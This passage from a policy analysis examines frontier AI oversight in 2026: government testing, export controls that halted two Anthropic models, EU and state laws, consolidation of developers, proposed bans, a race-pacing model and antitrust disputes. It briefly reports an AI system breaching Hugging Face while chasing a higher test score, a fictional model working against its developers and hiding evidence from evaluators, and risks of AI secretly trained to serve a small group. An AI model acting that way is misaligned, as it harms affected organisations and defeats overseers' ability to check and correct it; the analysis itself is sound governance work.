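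By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. At that rate, CAISI could more than cover the 14 to 16 new models a year that Kumar and Manning expected near the frontier. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. The number of serious faults the tests catch is unknown.

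CAISI's budget is small for this work. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI has about $15 million a year and would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP also estimates that each technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, so the budget could pay for at most about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing power. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, CAISI would have about $850 million.

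An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route for outside checks. It asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives them. The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model that is very good at designing pathogens could fall outside it. The order also rules out using the scheme to require a licence or approval for new models.

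The National Security Agency both sets the threshold, which is classified, and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the agency's errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the order relies on existing funds.

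Officials went through the finished testing framework with large developers at the White House on 4 August. Only a select group of companies would learn the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller developers soon complained, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the tests look for, but it also keeps companies outside the group from preparing for them.

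### The one time Washington stopped a model

In 2026, officials used export controls, a power intended for other purposes, to halt a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on hacking tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

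The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that a testing programme is voluntary in name only if companies risk this treatment by refusing. The threat probably brings more developers into the programme.

The order was only weakly connected to testing, however. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. If developers cannot tell which test findings would lead to a ban, the threat of one gives them less reason to look for faults and fix them. The order also worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

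### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a more routine power to remove a model. It applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, but the law still binds both.

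No developer needs the AI Office's approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Before then, the Commission had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that it reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model about two months after the model's launch.

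California and New York rely on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and many frameworks are vague enough to make that a serious obstacle to enforcement. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation, while the maximum EU fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

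| Check | Who is covered | Can it stop a release? | Staff or money | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | No | No government staff | None |
| CAISI agreements | Five companies in May 2026 | No | About $15 million a year | None |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Volunteers whose models have advanced hacking abilities | No | No dedicated funds | None |
| US export controls | Companies within reach of American law | Yes, as in June 2026 | Existing Commerce Department staff | Fines and prison |
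| EU AI Act | Models offered in the EU | No advance approval, but can order withdrawal | AI Office had over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California law | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | No | No testing staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Similar large developers | No | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

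### Who falls outside

The next table shows which voluntary checks cover each of thirteen prominent developers. The information for each check is as of the date given, and some companies may have joined since.

| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | Published framework, December 2025 | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
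| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Not graded | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Not graded | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | F | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | D- | No | No | No | No |
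| Z.ai | D- | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | Not graded | No | No | No | No |

All three leaders have agreed to let the American government test their models before release, so these agreements cover every developer able to deploy a new capability when it first appears on the market. But only five of the thirteen developers had such an agreement in May 2026. If the other ten reach the same capability some months later, coverage falls from 100 to 38 percent even if no company leaves the programme. This fall comes from existing firms catching up, rather than from new firms entering the market as in the earlier coverage model.

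None of the checks in the table covers the four Chinese developers. The Chinese government does review the security of chatbots before companies can offer them to the public, though it concentrates on political and other forbidden content. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed much of the credit they gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' voluntary actions.

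CAISI also tests Chinese models once their weights are public. NIST lists 2026 assessments of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If the government shares the results, hospitals and software companies can learn what attackers will soon be able to do. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

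People who run downloaded weights are harder for outside checks to reach than any developer. They have signed nothing, and in most cases nobody knows who they are. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less. That leaves ordinary criminal law, and the June executive order asks prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution may deter some attackers, but prosecutors can act only after someone has committed a crime.

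## Would fewer developers, or an agreement among them, make catastrophe less likely?

Outside checks reach only some developers, so several researchers have considered reducing the number of organisations that independently decide whether to build and deploy the most capable systems. In the earlier example, six developers each run an independent 2 percent risk a year. Replacing them with a single project would lower the total risk even if that project ran a 10 percent risk a year. But if nine tenths of each developer's risk came from a common cause, a single project with a 4 percent annual risk would be more dangerous than the six together.

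### Mergers, licences and a government project

Mergers are the most direct way to reduce the number of developers, but companies may merge to go faster. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two companies that trail the leader discuss pooling their resources to reach superintelligence first. They merge after someone leaks evidence that the leader's newest model is working against its own developers. Fiction can't show how likely this is, but the motive is plausible. Mergers that left two companies could also increase the danger, since two is usually the most dangerous number in Polborn's model.

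Rising costs alone would probably not leave just one developer, according to Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Licensing would leave the companies separate but require an authority's approval before any of them trained or released a more capable model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for this kind of government power to block dangerous models in June 2026. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, at least one of five developers wrongly favours a harmful release 58 percent of the time. If an authority with equally good but independent judgement also had to agree, the release would go ahead only about 9 percent of the time. Adding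 developers could not raise this figure above 16 percent, the authority's error rate, provided the authority judged the technology once instead of reconsidering it for each applicant.

Critics suspect licensing would mainly protect the companies that already have licences. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Licensing would do more for safety if it excluded newcomers for being reckless rather than for being small.

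The most complete form of consolidation is a single government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might create one without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and services and compel firms to accept defence contracts. The government could use the Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the government could do this without involving Congress or the courts.

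Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea, but suggests ways to make one safer. Technical staff would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could block the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. In effect, several people inside one project would hold a veto, which would make a mistaken release less likely if they judged independently.

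A project could also include other governments, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. The partners would have a say in one set of decisions, whereas separate national projects would each make their own.

### Would one Western project be safer?

Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good. Its main worry is concentration of power. A project with no Western competitor could keep its best systems to itself and would work closely with the American government. Few outsiders would have the expertise to discover whether someone had secretly trained its AI to serve a small group. In the worst case, that group could seize permanent control of the country.

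A single project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or it could do only the initial training and safety testing. Forethought replies that leaders with enough power could ignore such rules, while a company can't ignore its competitors. This objection matters even if the only aim is to avoid a dangerous deployment, because using AI to seize a country would be catastrophic misuse. A single project would reduce the number of groups that could do this but make it easier for the one that remained. Forethought also estimates the danger from misaligned AI at under 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates, and concedes that a higher figure might reverse its conclusion.

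A single project would also have no rivals to look for faults in its systems or compete with it to seem responsible. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the president orders two companies' models to test each other, though the more capable one hides so much evidence that officials can't be sure of the result. Hastings-Woodhouse's internal auditors could replace some of this scrutiny, but they might share their colleagues' blind spots, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. Scrutiny by rivals would have to be very effective to make up for the extra chances of failure that come with more developers. Six independent developers are as safe as one project with a 2 percent risk only if each has a risk of about 0.34 percent.

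Having several developers might still help if a careful one could protect the world from the others. Readers debated this in the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of Forethought's note. One compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are safe systems and others are dangerous, so more projects mean more draws. One of the note's writers replied that a single responsible lab could change the outcome by sharing a solution, producing convincing evidence of danger, or proving that safe methods can make money. The writer would rather have five projects, two of which had learned to align their AI, than one project with a two-in-five chance of learning how.

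Suppose that any project that has not learned to align its AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. The single project then has a 60 percent chance of causing one. With five projects, three are dangerous, so the five are safer only if the two successful ones have more than a 40 percent chance of converting or restraining all three others. The first commenter doubted that they could, because companies would have to give competitors valuable secrets and few customers could verify a claim of safety. The note's writer still favoured several projects for the next few years, but accepted that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. That concession matters here because a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe of that size.

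The same reasoning weakens the worry that a single project is a single point of failure. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, six developers would be six points of failure. The worry is justified only if another developer could contain the damage.

The effect on theft is harder to judge. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop theft by determined states. But a single project would hold a more valuable model, so attackers would try harder and might start sooner. It would also have many staff and buildings to protect. If six companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent, so a single project would reduce the risk of theft as long as its own chance was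 lower than that. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to stop ordinary criminals than to stop China.

Pooling computing power could also speed up progress and leave less time for safety research. But Forethought points out that a larger lead over China might let the United States slow down later, when the systems are most dangerous. Bureaucracy might cancel the speed-up, and a project that politicians created to beat China might be hard to pause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, because in their model concentrating a fixed pool of resources in fewer firms makes AGI later and safer. Their firms choose how to divide resources between speed and safety, whereas Forethought considers a project whose purpose might be to win the race.

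The benefit of merging Western developers may depend on how China responds. Of the thirteen prominent developers listed earlier, nine are Western and four Chinese. If each has an independent 2 percent risk of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. Merging the nine Western developers into one project with the same 2 percent risk would cut that to about 10 percent. But if the merger alarmed the Chinese developers into hurrying, and each one's risk tripled to 6 percent, the total would return to about 23 percent. China might instead merge its own developers, which would leave two projects rather than five, but those two would be racing each other directly.

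### Banning the most capable systems

A ban would try to stop anyone from reaching the point of deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt might last decades.

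The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Developers would need its approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which it would monitor. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. People could keep using existing models.

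The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. Inspectors would look for new methods in permitted training runs, and intelligence agencies would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the research.

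Critics can object that monitoring chips and researchers gives governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, and that legal limits could narrow the monitoring. They also recognise that a country could openly break the agreement. The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, then, if necessary, disrupt the project by other means. That could start a serious conflict, a risk that counting AI developers does not measure.

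A partial ban would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Raschka's more recent estimate of a three-month gap for the best open-weight model suggests that six months may be too long. The proposal also depends on stopping before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run. AI models have since broken into outside organisations' systems, so an agreement reached now might have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Controlling the use of weights that people have already downloaded would be extremely hard.

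### When two companies will slow down together

Companies could also stay separate and slow down because each expects the other to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses at every moment a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm advances.

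There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with *pacing*, in which firms that are level advance together at the speed of the threshold. An arrangement is stable if neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour. Write λ for the effective hazard, the constant level of danger that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real, possibly rising, danger. Then

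- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is how much faster the firms move when they race. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so they prefer to pace only if the danger outweighs that growth. A leader that slows down alone also loses some of its lead over its rival, so the upper limit contains α instead of α − β.

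If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances nine tenths as fast, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms will pace at much lower levels of danger. Faster safety research also raises the capability that firms can safely reach.

Between the two limits, the firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the leader slows until a racing rival catches up and then races again, it ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. A promise to slow down works only if it changes what the rival expects and does.

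Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the first example above, assuming a discount rate of 3 and a danger that is constant above the threshold. In one unit of time, a racing firm would multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival made no progress.

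| Hazard above the threshold | Stable when progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing is never stable |
| 0.6 | Both | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Both | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Both | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any lag |

If there is any lag, racing is also stable, even when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, observe their internal research.

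Pacing also requires the firms to start close to the threshold. If they are already far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much and being exposed to danger the whole time. No firm can measure where the real threshold is, so two firms that agreed on the principle of pacing could still disagree about whether it was time to slow down.

### A third company, or a tenth

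Fudenberg and Koh study only two companies, so any conclusions about larger groups are inferences. Adding companies first makes monitoring harder. If every company checks every other, two companies need one pair of mutual checks, three need three, and ten need 45. A shared evaluator would need only ten sets of inspectors for ten companies, but any one company that refused them could build a hidden lead.

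Companies are probably also more tempted to race when there are more of them. A leader that slows down lowers the danger only until the next company catches up, and in a larger group the next company is likely to be closer behind. Gan's model supports this, because when one of ten companies slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than eighty times what each company would be worth without it.

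A larger group is also more likely to include a company that thinks the danger is low. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of judging the danger high enough to pace, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two companies, 73 percent with three and 35 percent with ten. Scher and colleagues would limit a similar problem among governments by giving the United States and China initial control of the proposed agreement, while admitting as many other countries as possible. The leading companies could likewise agree first, but their agreement would soon fail if the others were only months behind.

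Even if pacing succeeds, a larger group of companies may carry more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, but this adds no danger because danger depends only on the most advanced company. If each company instead adds its own chance of theft or error, ten companies that reach the threshold together are more dangerous than two, however slowly they advance afterwards.

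### Slowing down and antitrust law

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). An AI system had recently breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

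On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea publicly the same day. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

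Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei and the employees' statement in July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026).

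According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation. They oppose a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". In the race models, however, competition discourages individual restraint. A law that slowed every company would avoid both the antitrust objection and this competitive pressure, at least for the companies it covered.

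Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even one that companies could verify. Gold (2026) reports that some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

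Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Freezing every company's position would favor the leader, but under the pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while its rival catches up. A useful test of the motives behind a proposal is therefore whether the leader would lose its lead.

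Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects comparing AI to dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds through their safeguards and training. This is a fair objection to calculations that hold p fixed, but when one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, every developer has to improve its odds. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the essay's principles for legislation include outside evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training.

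Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than the request for a waiver implied. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection. One of the two positions it offers, that existing principles make an exemption unnecessary, is close to Miller's. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

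New guidelines could make it easier for companies to exchange test results before a release, which would reduce the errors that lead one of them to go ahead alone. An agreement on pace is harder to defend legally, because slower improvement is the harm the subscribers allege.
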